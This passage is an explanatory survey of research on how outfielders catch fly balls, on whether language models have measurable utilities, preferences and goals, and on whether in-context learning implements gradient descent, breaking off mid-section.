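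For example, if the vertical tangent is 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 at three moments while the horizontal tangent is 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the ball's image rises along a straight line. If the third vertical value is 0.5 instead, the line bends down and the fielder should run forward. If the line bends up, the fielder should run back.

### Evidence from natural flights

McBeath's group supported their theory by observing that the tangents stayed roughly in proportion for most of each flight and that fielders followed slightly curved paths, as the theory predicts. But neither observation shows that fielders were trying to keep the image on a straight line.

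McLeod, Reed and Dienes looked for cases where the two rules would send a fielder in opposite directions. They launched tennis balls from almost 15 m up at five cricketers and a football goalkeeper, and analysed 165 catches. For each catch, they examined how the angles changed before the fielder started to run in or back. In a sample of 88 catches, the bend in the ball's image matched the direction of the run 51 times, no better than chance. It matched on all 44 runs forward but only 7 of the 44 runs back, because the image nearly always bent down wherever the ball was going. In a sample of the same size, the change in the elevation tangent matched the direction of the run 81 times.

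The same films suggested a simpler reason for the curved paths. Fielders began moving sideways an average of 220 milliseconds before they began moving in or back, apparently because it is easier to see whether a ball is going left or right. A fielder who starts sideways and adds the movement in or back later will follow a curve, whichever rule they use.

In a second experiment, five cricketers each caught balls on one fixed trajectory ten times from each of four starting positions. McLeod and his co-authors reasoned that a quantity fielders control should behave the same way on every catch, while one they do not control may vary. They measured how closely each tangent followed a straight line over time, using R², the share of a quantity's variation that a model accounts for. For the elevation tangent, the typical fielder's lowest R² was at least 0.98 from every position. For the horizontal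 tangent, the figures from one position ranged from 0.02 to 0.96, even though the fielder's starting point and the ball's trajectory were the same each time. Sometimes a fielder moved into line with the ball and sometimes approached it from the side. The straight image was therefore an occasional result of how people ran, not a general rule. The theory's geometry does not depend on distance, so this result still counts against it even though these balls flew shorter distances than baseballs do.

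Missed balls can show which cue a fielder is following more clearly than caught ones, because a fielder who can reach the ball keeps removing the cue by running. When the ball is out of reach, the fielder can't remove the cue, and it should show up in the measurements. Shaffer and McBeath published four such cases as support for their linear optical trajectory theory. McLeod, Reed and Dienes, in *The optic trajectory is not a lot of use*, replotted three of them, leaving out one where it was unclear which way the fielder should have run. All three balls landed behind the fielder, yet their images bent downwards, which in Shaffer and McBeath's theory is a cue to run forward. The elevation tangent was accelerating, as it should under Chapman's rule for a ball going overhead.

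These results count heavily against one theory, but they support the other less than they may seem to. The fielder who ran in from 90 m at 2.5 m/s could see an even rise without watching for one, for instance if they had calculated the landing point at the start and jogged there at a steady pace, just in time. McLeod and his co-authors conceded in 2001 that the pattern might be a by-product of some other strategy.

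*Paradoxical pop-ups* (2008) describes balls hit almost straight up with so much spin that their paths contain loops or sharp turns near the top. After the highest point, the spin makes such a ball speed up horizontally, whereas an ordinary ball would keep slowing down. Even professionals run one way and then the other beneath these balls, as they would if they were following optical cues that normally work. These errors don't show which theory is right, because a fielder who predicted the landing point from simple physics, without allowing for spin, would also go wrong.

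### Changing the flight while the player runs

An experimenter can't redirect a real ball in flight, so only the fielder's running can alter how the elevation angle changes. Virtual reality lets the experimenter change the ball's path. In *How soccer players head the ball*, McLeod, Reed and colleagues fitted two experienced amateur footballers with headsets that showed a park and a ball flying towards them from almost 20 m away. Each player tried to head the ball 480 times.

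On half of these trials the ball left its natural arc partway through its flight and continued in a straight line. It still arrived at the same point at the same moment, so a player who had already worked out where to go had no reason to change course. But if the player kept going as before, the elevation angle stopped rising. A player who relied on a rising angle should therefore run forward to make it rise again.

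Both players did so about 300 milliseconds after the change, and ended up an average of 14.5 cm further forward. Their success rates at heading the ball fell, from 75 to 66 per cent for one player and from 74 to 57 per cent for the other. In a second experiment, with two more players, the ball went to one side and suddenly sped up or slowed down. Neither player needed to run in or back, but about 300 milliseconds later they moved back if the angle had begun to rise faster and forward if it had begun to rise more slowly.

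The players did more than the simple rule requires. When the ball sped up, the angle suddenly began rising faster, then kept rising at a decreasing rate, which should have satisfied the rule. The players still moved to bring the angle back towards its earlier course. McLeod and colleagues infer that players remember how the angle has been changing and expect it to keep changing smoothly.

These experiments are strong evidence against the idea that a player looks at the start of the flight, decides where the ball will land and runs there. They are weaker evidence against a player who keeps revising a prediction, because that player would also take a sudden change in the ball's flight into account. The group acknowledges that any strategy that relies on continuous feedback and assumes a natural arc might also lead a player to run forward in the first experiment.

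Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren published a larger test in 2009. According to Brown University, where they ran it, eight baseball and four softball players from the varsity teams chased virtual fly balls around a space 40 feet square. Some of the balls followed physically impossible paths. The players watched the ball continuously and ran forward or back in a way that cancelled its optical acceleration. According to Aguado and López-Moliner (2025), in *The predictive outfielder*, the results favoured a version of Chapman's theory in which players follow a separate rule for sideways movement, keeping the ball in a constant direction. This is a further problem for the linear theory, which ties sideways movement to movement forward and back.

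Warren concluded that fielders do not need to do "heavy computation" to find the landing point. The study is evidence against a model in which the fielder makes a single forecast. It is weaker evidence against a model that updates its forecast from what the fielder sees, like the one Aguado and López-Moliner later built.

### Changing gravity

Chapman's tangent, gt/(2v), rises at a constant rate whatever the value of g. A fielder on the Moon could therefore use Chapman's rule unchanged, but one who predicts the landing point needs the correct value of g. Aguado and López-Moliner used this difference to compare the rule with their predictive model.

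Their model starts from the ball's apparent size. A ball that is s metres wide and takes up an angle of θ radians in the field of view is about s/θ metres away. Multiplying this distance by the rate at which the elevation angle first rises gives the ball's upward speed. Twice the upward speed, divided by g, is the time until the ball is back at eye height:

flight time = 2 × s × (rate of rise of the angle) / (g × θ).

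A football 0.22 m wide at a distance of 40 m spans an angle of 0.0055 radians. If its elevation angle starts to rise at 0.43 radians per second, its upward speed is 17.2 m/s and it will be in the air for 3.5 seconds. The model uses this time and the ball's horizontal motion to calculate where the ball will land. It repeats the estimate as the fielder moves, and sets the target running speed to the remaining distance divided by the remaining time.

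If gravity were 10 per cent stronger and the flight still lasted 3.5 seconds, the ball would have to leave faster, at 18.9 m/s. Someone who assumes Earth's gravity would predict a flight of 3.85 seconds and a landing point further away than the real one, so we would expect them to run too far back.

The researchers tested 12 volunteers but excluded one whose eye-tracking data were too noisy. Each volunteer wore a headset and saw 900 ball flights. The ball always started 40 m away and landed 3 m from where the person stood, in one of ten directions. Gravity was normal, 10 per cent weaker or 10 per cent stronger, and the ball was a standard football or one 10 per cent smaller or larger. Flights lasted between 3.15 and 3.85 seconds. The ball disappeared after 90 per cent of the flight. The volunteers continued to where they thought it would land and pressed a button when they thought it had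 returned to eye height. They received no feedback on their performance.

A catching strategy alone does not determine a fielder's path, because a runner has inertia and reacts late. Kistemaker, Faber and Beek (2009), in *Catching fly balls*, had already pointed out that studies supporting Chapman's rule left out both. Aguado and López-Moliner therefore gave each theory a controller, a set of equations that turns what the fielder sees or predicts into changes in speed. They fitted each controller's six adjustable numbers to the average paths under normal gravity. The rival to their own model combined Chapman's rule with the constant direction for sideways movement that Fink's group had studied.

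When gravity was stronger and the ball landed in front of them, the volunteers took a clearly more curved route. The predictive model got the direction of this change right, while the heuristic model predicted a less curved route. If gravity is 10 per cent stronger and the flight lasts just as long, every tangent in the table above is 10 per cent larger, and so is the slowing that a fielder at 90 m would see. This may be why a simulated runner who reacts to the slowing heads forward more directly.

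The models' overall fits were much closer. The predictive model accounted for about 98 per cent of the variation in the volunteers' average running speed, both sideways and in depth. The heuristic model accounted for 94 per cent sideways and 96 per cent in depth, but did not reproduce how people slowed down sideways late in the flight. Either model would look good on these figures alone. The direction of the shift in the paths is better evidence, because the heuristic model predicted the opposite shift for balls landing in front.

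The predictive model did have the advantage of an extra adjustable number, the weight it gave to Earth's gravity as opposed to the simulated gravity. The researchers chose this weight to fit the paths under all three conditions, and the best value was 0.19. With that weight, the model predicts that the ball will stay up for about 3.56 seconds under stronger gravity instead of the actual 3.5 seconds, a much smaller error than assuming Earth's gravity would produce.

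The researchers refitted two of the rival model's parameters to the altered gravities, and then four, but it still could not reproduce the trend. This answers the objection that the predictive model did better only because it had one more parameter. It doesn't rule out every strategy that uses optical cues. Players who expect the angle to change in a familiar way, as the 2008 experiments suggest they do, might also be misled by unfamiliar gravity.

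Under normal gravity the two models make almost the same predictions, and Chapman's derivation helps to explain why. With the right values for gravity and ball size, the predictive model directs the fielder to the landing point at close to the speed needed to arrive with the ball. Anyone who runs there at a steady speed and arrives on time sees the tangent rise evenly, and so cancels optical acceleration without trying to. A fielder who deliberately cancels it reaches the same place at the same time. Because Fink's experiment did not vary gravity, Aguado and López-Moliner do not think his findings contradict theirs. But their own experiment used only natural arcs, so it does not show how their model would behave if a ball left its arc in mid-air.

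Their study has other weaknesses. Eleven people ran 3 m in a room, much less than the 30 m a professional might run across a field, and there was no air resistance. The model did not reproduce the effect of gravity on sideways speed. It also predicts that people who assume a football is the normal size will be misled by a larger or smaller one, but ball size had no reliable effect on where they ran. The researchers suggest that people could judge the size from the difference between the two eyes' views, or could learn that the ball always started from the same distance.

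When the volunteers judged the ball's return after it had disappeared, both size and gravity did affect their timing, in the direction the model predicts. But these judgements fitted a weight of about 0.5 for Earth's gravity, compared with 0.19 for the running. It makes sense that people would rely more on what they already know once they can no longer see the ball. However, the researchers fitted both weights to the results, so another experiment is needed to test whether the weight changes in this way.

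It is also unclear in what sense fielders use gravity. Aguado and López-Moliner lean towards treating it as a constraint that shapes what a person can work out from the visible scene. They don't claim that the visual system stores a value for gravity, and they allow that some combination of visual cues might be enough. On this reading, the equations describe what information is available to a fielder and how it relates to the landing point, but don't specify how the brain uses it.

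### Can a simple rule also be the best plan?

Belousov and his colleagues questioned whether rules and calculation are competing explanations. They simulated a catcher that plans. At each moment it estimates the ball's position and speed, and how uncertain that estimate is. The uncertainty shrinks while the catcher looks at the ball and grows when it looks away. The catcher chooses the movements with the lowest expected total penalty for missing the ball, being uncertain about it and using energy. It carries out the first of these movements, observes the result and plans again. The researchers based its top speed on Usain Bolt's sprint data and made it slower when running backwards.

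The researchers first gave the model an ordinary catch, in which the ball flew 15 m in 3 seconds and the catcher began about 6 m from the landing point. The catcher kept its eyes on the ball and ran along a slight curve, as people do. Its behaviour agreed with all four rules taken from the literature. The tangent of the ball's elevation angle rose evenly, as in Chapman's rule. The ball's direction stayed constant to within 5 degrees. The catcher's gaze turned as a related tracking rule requires, and the ball's image moved along a nearly straight line. Doubling all the distances made little difference. Yet *Computational elements of natural vision* points out that the model neither measures nor represents any of the angles in these rules.

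An even rise in the tangent is weak evidence that a fielder is monitoring the tangent, because a system built on entirely different principles also produces one as a by-product. Experiments that disturb the ball's flight provide better evidence, but a planner that watches the ball throughout would also respond to a disturbance.

In another set of simulations, the ball went over the catcher's head, too far to reach by running backwards. The catcher turned round, sprinted with its back to the ball, and then turned again to watch it for the last part of the run. All four rules failed, even in that last part. A fielder who isn't looking at the ball can't adjust to its angle, and needs some estimate of where it is going. The physicist Peter Brancazio wrote that the best outfielders can do this, and Mays's catch is the famous example. But it seems to be uncommon. *When a Fly Ball Is Out of Reach*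 (Postma, Smith and colleagues, 2017) cites experiments in which people kept their eyes on the ball even when it flew over them.

The simulated catcher relied more on prediction when its reaction delay was long and the ball's flight was predictable. It then turned towards the landing point and ran. When its predictions were unreliable, it looked back at the ball several times. Belousov's group suggest that an outfielder with three seconds can rely on watching the ball, whereas the catcher behind home plate, who has a fraction of a second, may have to predict.

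Belousov and colleagues present this as a unifying explanation of the rival theories. It removes part of the conflict, since a strategy can have simple steps, which makes it a heuristic, and still perform optimally. But their explanation is at Marr's computational level, and it leaves open what steps people follow. They compared the simulation with published findings about human catches and ran no new experiment on people. On an ordinary catch, a fielder who had learned Chapman's rule through years of practice would run in much the same way as their planner. In that case the planner would be a good as-if model, and Chapman's rule would be the process model. If fielders do continually predict the ball's position, the planner would be the process model and Chapman's rule the as-if model.

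### Knowing that a ball is out of reach

Fielders often give up on a ball long before it lands, but Chapman's rule gives them little basis for doing so. If the tangent isn't rising evenly, the fielder should change speed, but the rule doesn't specify by how much. A ball 1 m up and 1 m away appears at the same 45 degrees as one 10 m up and 10 m away, so the angle alone doesn't determine the ball's distance. A fielder could conclude from the rule that the ball is uncatchable only if he or she is already running flat out and still sees the rise speeding up or slowing down.

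Postma, Smith and their co-authors tested this with six people who had long experience of ball sports, though not of baseball. A machine fired tennis balls towards each person from 20 m away, 96 times, and they had to shout "no" as soon as they realised they could not reach one. The researchers analysed 218 of these calls. On average, people called after 1.4 seconds, while running at 46 per cent of their top speed, though some were standing still when they called. The person had exceeded 90 per cent of their top speed at any point before the call in only two cases.

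These judgements can't have come from optical acceleration cancellation alone. The researchers did not independently establish that every ball people gave up on was out of reach, but nobody called "no" and then caught the ball. It would explain the calls better if people had some sense of where and when the ball would land and compared that with how fast they could run. A predictive model like that of Aguado and López-Moliner provides both the place and the time. But people don't necessarily use the prediction to steer, since a fielder might judge from one set of cues that a ball is within reach and then rely on Chapman's rule to get there. Postma and colleagues conclude that catching needs a new theory of control that accounts for what the fielder is able to do.

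### Where the dispute stands

The experiments make it unlikely that fielders on ordinary catches make one prediction and stop watching, and they show that the straight-line theory fails as a general rule. The main remaining disagreement is whether fielders cancel the ball's optical acceleration or continually revise a prediction. McLeod's and Fink's groups disturbed the ball's path under normal gravity, while Aguado and López-Moliner changed gravity without otherwise disturbing the path. A stronger test would fix the parameters of both models in advance and then compare the models on disturbed flights under several strengths of gravity.

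Studying more ordinary catches, however precisely, would have done little to separate the models, because the models make the same predictions about ordinary catches. Researchers made progress by working out where the predictions differ and creating those conditions. Even then, a failed prediction counts against the version tested, and a revised version may survive. For example, the heuristic model that failed when gravity changed had no memory of how the angle normally behaves, and the predictor that failed when the ball changed course could not update its forecast.

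Different fielders may also use different methods. In the 2008 experiments, all four players used the elevation angle in a similar way to control how far they ran in or back, but they differed in how they moved sideways. Averaging their paths, as the gravity study did with its volunteers, could produce a route that none of them took.

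## What is shown when an AI system behaves as if it had goals or preferences?

A language model asked to choose between a kayak and a car will pick one. If its choices over many pairs are consistent enough, a researcher can summarise them in a utility function and predict choices the model hasn't made yet. Friedman and Savage claimed only that people behave as if they compared utilities. Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) went further in *Utility Engineering*, concluding that value systems emerge in language models "in a meaningful sense" and suggesting that these systems may actively influence the models' decisions.

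### Fitting a utility function to forced choices

Their procedure starts with a prompt that describes two outcomes, A and B, asks which the model would prefer, and allows only "A" or "B" as an answer. Because answers can vary between runs, the researchers usually give the model each prompt ten times. They also swap the order of the outcomes.

They then fit a random-utility model. It treats the utility of an outcome as a random draw from a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², and supposes that the language model picks whichever outcome gets the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

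P(x over y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. Φ(0) is 0.5, for example, so two outcomes with equal means are each chosen half the time.

Suppose the model chooses between pairs of three outcomes: global poverty falls by 10 per cent, the model receives a car, and the model receives a kayak. It picks less poverty over the car 18 times out of 20, and the car over the kayak 14 times out of 20. For simplicity, every variance is 0.5, so the square root is 1. Since Φ(1.28) is 0.9 and Φ(0.52) is 0.7, the first pair of means must differ by 1.28 and the second by 0.52. Only differences matter, so the kayak can have a mean of 0, which puts the car at 0.52 and less poverty at 1.80.

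These numbers predict the choice for the pair not yet asked about. Φ(1.80) is 0.96, so the model should pick less poverty over the kayak about 19 times out of 20. If it picks the kayak 15 times out of 20, its preferences run in a circle and no set of means can fit them. With hundreds of outcomes, the researchers use a computer to search for the means and variances that best fit the answers, then test them on pairs they left out of the fitting.

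A good fit means that the choices come close to a single consistent ranking, but it gives little evidence of how the AI system makes them. A system that weighs the consequences of each outcome could produce the same ranking as one that predicts which answer a kind and sensible person would give.

### What the utilities predicted

Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, from very small ones to the leading systems of 2024, on choices among 500 outcomes. A utility function predicted held-out choices better in larger models. Circular preferences also became rarer as models grew, falling below 1 per cent of sampled triples in the largest. Larger models came closer to valuing gambles as expected utility theory requires.

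The researchers also asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a museum fire. The largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60 per cent of the time. This is better evidence than more A-or-B questions would be, because the format is different, but the model is still only stating what it would choose.

In one part of the study, the researchers trained linear probes to predict an outcome's utility from a model's activations as it read a description of that outcome alone. In larger models, these probes predicted choices almost as well as the fitted utilities did, so information related to the ranking is present before the model compares two outcomes. But the researchers don't report changing those activations to see whether the choices changed, so the study doesn't show whether the model uses this information when it chooses.

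The researchers changed the preferences of Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, by training it to answer as a simulated assembly of US citizens would. Its agreement with the assembly on new questions rose from 73.2 to 90.6 per cent. They describe this as rewriting the model's utilities. But the training adjusted the probabilities of the answers, so the result would look much the same if the model had no internal utilities and had only learned to give different answers.

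### Do the preferences survive a change of question?

To get the study's most widely discussed result, the researchers fitted a curve for each country relating the number of people saved to the utility of saving them. They then found the numbers at which two countries' curves gave equal utility. By this measure, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, would trade about ten lives in the United States for one in Japan.

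Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, suspected that the forced choice was responsible. They asked GPT-4o to rate its preference between pairs of the same 11 countries. The model favoured some countries over others on a four-point scale with no neutral option, but when they added a fifth point meaning "no preference", it chose that point in every comparison.

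The experiment by Khan and colleagues shows that utilities fitted to forced choices failed to predict the answers to a closely related question. It isn't an exact replication, because they averaged ratings instead of calculating exchange rates. Nor does it prove that GPT-4o values all lives equally. The model may have a slight leaning that shows only under pressure, and may also have learned that the acceptable answer is to treat everyone alike. Mazeika and colleagues had noted that the model may deny such preferences when asked outright.

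Smaller changes to a prompt also affect a model's answers. Khan and colleagues put 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five leading models, listing the answers in ascending or descending order and asking for either a number or the full text of an answer. The models' answers often shifted by more than the typical difference between countries in the human data. For moral dilemmas, *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?* (2026) compares four versions of a prompt, one with the order reversed, and reports effects of 69 to 100 percentage points. Its author argues that no version gives privileged access to the model's real disposition.

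Mazeika and colleagues had run their own checks, in which they translated the questions into seven languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and buried the questions in long software logs. For both GPT-4o and a smaller version of it, the utilities stayed highly correlated across these changes. But every check still offered a choice between only two outcomes, so the checks don't address the objection about the missing neutral option.

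When offered $3,000 or a car, GPT-4o answered "A" regardless of which was listed first. With $10,000 it chose the money in both orders, and with $1,000 it chose the car in both. The researchers infer that always answering "A" is a learned way of expressing indifference, and they point out that averaging over both orders makes the utilities fit the model's choices much better.

A cruder process, a fixed bias towards whichever outcome is listed first, would give the same results. The bias would decide the answer when two outcomes are nearly equal but would be too small to matter when they are far apart. Averaging over both orders would cancel it, so the fit would improve here as well. The pattern is good evidence that GPT-4o's answers depend on the outcomes and not just on their position, but it can't show whether choosing by position is a way of expressing indifference or a fixed bias.

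### Do models act on these preferences?

People sometimes say they prefer one thing and then choose another, so economists trust choices with consequences more than stated preferences. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026), in *AI Revealed Preferences*, applied this idea to 20 models, the most capable of which were GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each model had to choose one of two tasks and then start it.

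More capable models again had fewer circular preferences when choosing which of two questions to answer (a correlation of −0.67). The correlation was −0.60 after the researchers removed six models with a strong bias towards either the first or the second option. For professional tasks, the same step left a correlation of only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance. Wang and colleagues prefer the figures for all the models, because a circular preference is incoherent whatever causes it. That is fair for describing behaviour, but more capable models may have fewer circular preferences because they have less position bias, rather than because their values are more consistent.

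Wang and colleagues found that models were more inclined to choose the shorter version of a task when it was tedious, such as sorting words alphabetically, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. Nearly all the models also preferred questions that the researchers had constructed from what models write when told to write anything they like. The researchers call this "leisure"-seeking, with "leisure" in quotation marks, and use "preference" to mean only a disposition to choose. A network trained to continue text might favour a question simply because the answer is the kind of text it tends to produce.

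Having to do the work counts against a choice only if the work matters to the system, and whether it does is part of what is in question. A more direct test is to see whether a model works harder for outcomes it ranks highly. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) first used the method of Mazeika and colleagues to fit utilities to seven models. The utilities predicted 94.4 per cent of held-out choices on average. The researchers then asked the models to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition. They promised in the prompt that a sponsor would fund a particular outcome if the entry won. The outcome came from either the top or the bottom third of that model's ranking. A panel of other models judged the entries without seeing the promise.

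| Comparison | How often the first entry won |
|---|---|
| High-ranked against low-ranked outcome | 51.2% |
| Instruction to make a strong effort against no such instruction | 76.8% |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% |
| Harmful outcome against no outcome | 40.5% |

The first figure is indistinguishable from chance. The other three show that the models could write better or worse and that the judges could tell the difference. A high-ranked outcome did no better than a low-ranked one, even when the gap in utility was large. Letting the models reason before writing essays made no difference.

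A defender of the utilities could say that the models didn't believe in the sponsor, just as a person who cares about poverty might ignore an implausible promise from a stranger. The fourth comparison weakens this defence, because the models did write worse when the promised outcome was harmful. But it doesn't rule the defence out, since the models may have learned to react to harmful requests whether or not they believe them. Zhou and Ackerman also cite work by Katarina Slama and colleagues, who found that preferences predicted the models' advice on donations and their refusals, while the effects on task performance were mixed or absent. So far, the fitted utilities look like a good as-if model of what language models choose and recommend, but a poor one of how hard they try.

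### A score for goal-directedness

Utilities describe what a system seems to want, but not how strongly its behaviour suggests that it is pursuing any goal at all. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) scores this by how much better one can predict the system's actions by supposing that it has a certain goal than by guessing at random.

In their example a mouse stands in the middle of a corridor with cheese at one end. It sees where the cheese is and goes left or right. Getting the cheese has a utility of 1 and missing it a utility of −1. The hypothesis that the mouse wants cheese has to allow for clumsy mice as well as perfect ones, so it includes an adjustable number, β, for competence:

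probability of going towards the cheese = e^β / (e^β + e^−β).

At β = 0 the mouse moves at random, and as β grows it heads for the cheese more reliably. The researcher chooses the β that best predicts the mouse's behaviour, takes the average logarithm of the probability assigned to the mouse's actual moves, and subtracts the same average for random guessing.

If the mouse goes to the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction gives that move a probability of 0.8. The average logarithm of the probability given to the mouse's actual move is then 0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 = −0.50. A guess that gives each move a probability of 0.5 averages ln 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two actions, and a mouse that moves at random scores 0.

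The score also depends on how hard the goal is to reach. MacDermott and colleagues computed the best way to move through a small grid to a target area, then enlarged the area. The score for that goal fell as the area grew, because more ways of moving would have ended there anyway, so getting there was weaker evidence of trying to reach it.

The measure has limits, most of which its authors state. The score depends on which variables the researcher looks at. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score if the "goal" can be to perform exactly those actions, so measuring how far a language model is directed towards the text it writes would be uninformative. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because a negative β predicts its behaviour perfectly.

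In *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue that such difficulties can't be fixed and that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Their main objection is about how specifically to describe a goal. A mouse that runs to the cheese might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or anything that stops its hunger, or it might want to keep the cheese from another mouse, and each description fits the run equally well. They add that with two mice, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do, and the calculations quickly become unmanageable.

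They also doubt that looking inside a system would help, because different systems can pursue the same goal by different means. To illustrate, they trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two sorting tasks, and then trained a classifier to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifier did no better than chance. This is weak evidence about goals, because the networks only sorted points and did not act on anything, and another method of reading the weights might have succeeded.

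The objection about description is stronger, but further experiments can answer much of it. If researchers swap the cheese for a different piece, feed the mouse beforehand or remove the other mouse, the competing descriptions predict different behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that a score reflects the fit between a system and a chosen model of it. The score depends on that choice, but it isn't a matter of opinion. A train's speed also depends on what it is measured against, and two people who measure it against the track will agree.

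### The same behaviour with the opposite goal

A mouse that runs from cheese may dislike cheese and be good at avoiding it, or it may want cheese and be perfectly bad at getting it. More experiments on its behaviour cannot show which. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They divide an agent into a reward function, which scores how much the agent wants each action in each situation, and a planner, which turns a reward function into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour and must infer both from it.

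Suppose a system can press a red button or a blue one, and always presses red. At least three accounts fit:

| Planner | Reward for red | Reward for blue | Button pressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational: takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Red |
| Anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Red |
| Indifferent: presses red whatever the rewards | 0 | 0 | Red |

The indifferent planner is compatible with any rewards, including 1 for blue and 0 for red. Watching for longer doesn't help, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer knows what the agent would do in every possible situation. The uncertainty also means that whatever a machine does to help such an agent, the machine's shortfall is at least half the worst possible under some reward function that fits the agent's behaviour.

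Scientists often choose the simplest of several theories that fit equally well. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the planner and the reward function. Any such program also yields the agent's behaviour, by running the planner on the reward function. A program that produces the behaviour needs only a few more lines of code, such as "reward 1 for whatever the agent does, 0 for everything else", to produce any of the three accounts in the table. All three are therefore about as short as any account can be.

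A sensible account of a person is probably longer, because it has to separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. For example, it has to specify how much an irrelevant number raises the price they will pay for chocolate. Even if this account were short, reversing the sign of every reward and making the planner pursue the opposite of its reward would add very little to the account's length. So we can't use simplicity to distinguish a person's goals from their exact opposites.

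The proof about signs and the three accounts holds for any reasonable programming language, though someone could contrive a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that sensible accounts are long, and support this with evidence that people disagree about what is rational. They conclude that an observer needs assumptions about what counts as a mistake, and can't get them from behaviour alone.

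Fitted utilities depend on an assumption of this kind, because the random-utility formula assumes that the model tends to choose what it prefers. In the example with three outcomes, one could instead set the means at 0 for the kayak, −0.52 for the car and −1.80 for less poverty, and suppose that the model picks the outcome with the lower draw. Every predicted probability would stay the same, but the order of preference would be reversed.

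Evidence from inside the system can narrow the possible explanations. Suppose an engineer finds the two rewards stored in the button-pressing machine and adds 2 to the one for red. The rational machine keeps pressing red, the anti-rational one switches to blue, and the indifferent one behaves as before. But the engineer could equally call the anti-rational machine's numbers penalties, which would make it a rational machine that minimises penalties. The intervention shows how the machine's choice depends on the stored numbers, but calling them wants or aversions still requires an assumption about what counts as doing well.

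### Is predictive success all there is to having a goal?

The philosopher Daniel Dennett's view implies that much of this worry is misplaced. Predicting a chess computer's moves from the physics of its circuits or the design of its program is usually hopeless in practice. It is much easier to assume that the computer wants to win, knows the rules and will make a good move. Dennett called this the intentional stance. He held that if it reliably predicts what a system does, the system really has those goals and beliefs, and there is no further fact to discover inside it.

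Dennett's position is stricter than it may sound. It assumes that the system is more or less rational, which is the sort of assumption Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer needs. It also doesn't support saying that a stone wants to stay where it is, because physics already predicts that the stone will stay, and attributing a want to it adds nothing. MacDermott and colleagues built their score on Dennett's idea, and subtracting the success of random guessing is one way to test whether attributing a goal improves prediction.

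The usual reply is that predictions about new situations depend on what produces the behaviour. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine a mouse that finds cheese by looking for something yellow. As long as all the cheese is yellow and nothing else is, "it wants cheese" and "it wants yellow things" both score 0.69. If half the trials instead have white cheese at one end of the corridor and a yellow sponge at the other, the mouse gets the cheese only half the time, so the score for cheese drops to 0 while the score for yellow stays at 0.69. MacDermott and colleagues note this weakness themselves, and suggest that true goals, unlike spurious ones, would keep predicting behaviour well when conditions change.

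Dennett's followers can accept all of this and say that the mouse wanted yellow things all along, because that goal predicts its behaviour over the wider range of situations. But nobody could have known this from the earlier trials, however many there were. Someone who had found that the mouse's turns depended on its response to colour and not on smell could have predicted the result before putting a sponge in the corridor. Even if a goal is only a pattern of behaviour, knowing the mechanism gives us evidence about how far the pattern extends.

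## Does a language model that learns from examples in its prompt run a known learning algorithm?

Given the prompt "sea: mer, dog: chien, house:", a language model will usually continue with "maison". It picks up the task from two examples without any change to its weights, which researchers call in-context learning. In 2022, two groups proposed that transformers, the attention-based networks behind most language models, do this by running a standard learning algorithm on the examples during a single pass from input to output. The leading candidate was gradient descent, the method engineers use to train networks. The claim holds for some very small networks trained only on regression problems. Nobody has shown that it holds for language models trained on ordinary text, and the tests so far are evidence against its simplest versions.

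### A gradient step that attention can compute

The usual test case is linear regression, which *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022) used to study transformers. Each prompt lists pairs (x, y) that follow a hidden rule, y = w · x, and ends with a new x, the query. Both w and x are usually lists of numbers, and w · x is their inner product, the sum of the products of their matching entries. Because w changes from prompt to prompt, the network has to work out the rule from the examples.

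Gradient descent starts from a guess, here w = 0, and moves it in the direction that reduces the error fastest. If the error is half the average squared difference between w · x and y over N examples, one step of size η changes w by

−(η/N) × sum of (w · xᵢ − yᵢ) xᵢ.

With w = 0 at the start, the new w is (η/N) times the sum of yᵢxᵢ. The prediction for a query q is therefore

(η/N) × sum of yᵢ (xᵢ · q).

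Attention also computes a weighted sum of activations from earlier positions. In linear attention, a simplified version, each weight is an inner product. Ordinary attention rescales the weights so that they are positive and add up to 1. If the weight for each example is xᵢ · q and the activation is yᵢ, linear attention computes exactly the sum above. Von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues published this construction in *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (2022).

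Whether a model's predictions can distinguish one gradient step from least squares depends on the prompt. Suppose x and w are single numbers, η/N is 0.2 and the query is 3. On the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), one gradient step predicts 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 4 × 6) = 6. Least squares, which finds the w with the smallest total squared error, gets w = 2 and also predicts 6. If both examples are (1, 2), the gradient step predicts 0.2 × (2 × 3 + 2 × 3) = 2.4, but least squares still predicts 6.

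A third method, ridge regression, adds a penalty of λw² to the squared error, which pulls w towards zero. With λ = 3, it agrees with the gradient step on the second prompt but not on the first:

| Method | (1, 2) and (2, 4) | (1, 2) and (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| One gradient step | 6 | 2.4 |
| Least squares | 6 | 6 |
| Ridge regression, λ = 3 | 3.75 | 2.4 |

### Does training produce the construction?

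The algebra proves that a transformer could take a gradient step, but not that a trained transformer does. Similarly, we can't work out which program a particular laptop is running just from knowing that a laptop can run the loop program.

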